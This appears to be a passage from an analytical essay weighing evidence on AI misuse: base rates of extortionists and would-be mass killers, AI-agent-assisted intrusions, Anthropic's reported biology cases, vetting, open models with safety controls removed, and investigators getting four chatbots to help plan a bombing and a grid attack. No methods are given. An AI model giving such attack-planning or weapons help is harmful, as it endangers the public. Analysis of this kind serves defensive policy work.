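The fact that most known attackers wanted money also doesn't show that would-be mass killers are rare. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would use a powerful AI system to extort money, and that one in ten million wants mass death. A billion users would then include 100,000 extortionists and 100 people who want mass death. If there were ten times as many people who want mass death, they would still be only 1% as numerous as the extortionists. Company reports would mostly describe extortionists in either case, and the difference probably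 wouldn't show up in a handful of striking case studies.

Computer crime is also easier to finish. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates sometimes took full control of a victim's systems within about three hours of stealing a first password or token. Attackers lose little when an attempt fails, and they can immediately try another company. Some of the Chinese-speaking group's AI agents kept searching for software flaws while the operators were away, so the operators needed less persistence themselves. Biological work allows much less of this speed and automation, because somebody still has to do the laboratory work and may wait weeks to learn that it has failed. People are also more willing to launch an attack that they know will not kill anybody, as Kurzweil argued about computer viruses.

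### The biology cases

Anthropic's 2026 report also describes five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could help with weapons. Three cases involved dangerous viruses, and the other two involved toxins or venoms. Anthropic says it knows of no other company that has published evidence of this kind.

All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Several worked on projects with state support, and they or the services they used had evaded Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science. CNN's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips) describes all 35 as potentially concerning, which makes the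 finding sound more alarming.

Unlike Amodei's disturbed loner, these people had the training, the laboratories and an ordinary professional reason to do the work. If any of it was for weapons, a government probably wanted them, and the scientists may not have known. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so asking what each of them wanted would not have revealed the danger.

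Novices may have tried to use AI in attacks even though none appear in these five cases. Anthropic's filters are meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and Anthropic says that users who openly state malice are often unsophisticated. Someone who announced a plan to start an epidemic would probably be refused, and the attempt would teach Anthropic little about hidden misuse. Such requests would be valuable evidence about motive, but Anthropic does not report how many it receives.

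Even a full conversation may not reveal a skilled user's motive, because someone developing a vaccine can ask the same question about a virus as someone developing a weapon. Anthropic concludes that filters alone cannot tell the two apart and that companies should offer the strongest biological abilities only to users they have vetted. Vetting uses a person's employer and history as a proxy for their intentions. Bruce Ivins, the probable anthrax attacker, would have passed many such checks.

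### Whom the records miss

Companies can only report on users they detect. Someone who runs a downloadable model on a private computer leaves the developer no record. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, tested 27 models and found that about a third of their responses would have given an attacker usable help. Downloadable models with their safety controls removed complied with almost every request. A cautious attacker therefore has good reason to avoid the companies that publish threat reports.

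Safeguards, though far from reliable, also affect the evidence from the main chatbots. In 2026, federal investigators posing as members of the public got four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, to help them plan a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the power grid, according to Meyer (2026), *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*. When safeguards work, they hide what would have happened without them. A person who is refused may lose interest, find another model or buy a gun. The company usually sees only that the questions stopped, so it usually can't tell whether the person gave up or switched to another method.

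The period is also short, with less than two years between the Las Vegas explosion and December 2026. No AI-assisted attacker is publicly known to have released a contagious disease in that time. If such attacks happened at an average rate of one a year, the chance of seeing none would be about 15%, and at one every ten years it would be about 82%. If such a project usually takes six months or more, as Righetti's survey suggested, anyone who began with the much stronger models released in the autumn of 2026 would probably still be working on it.
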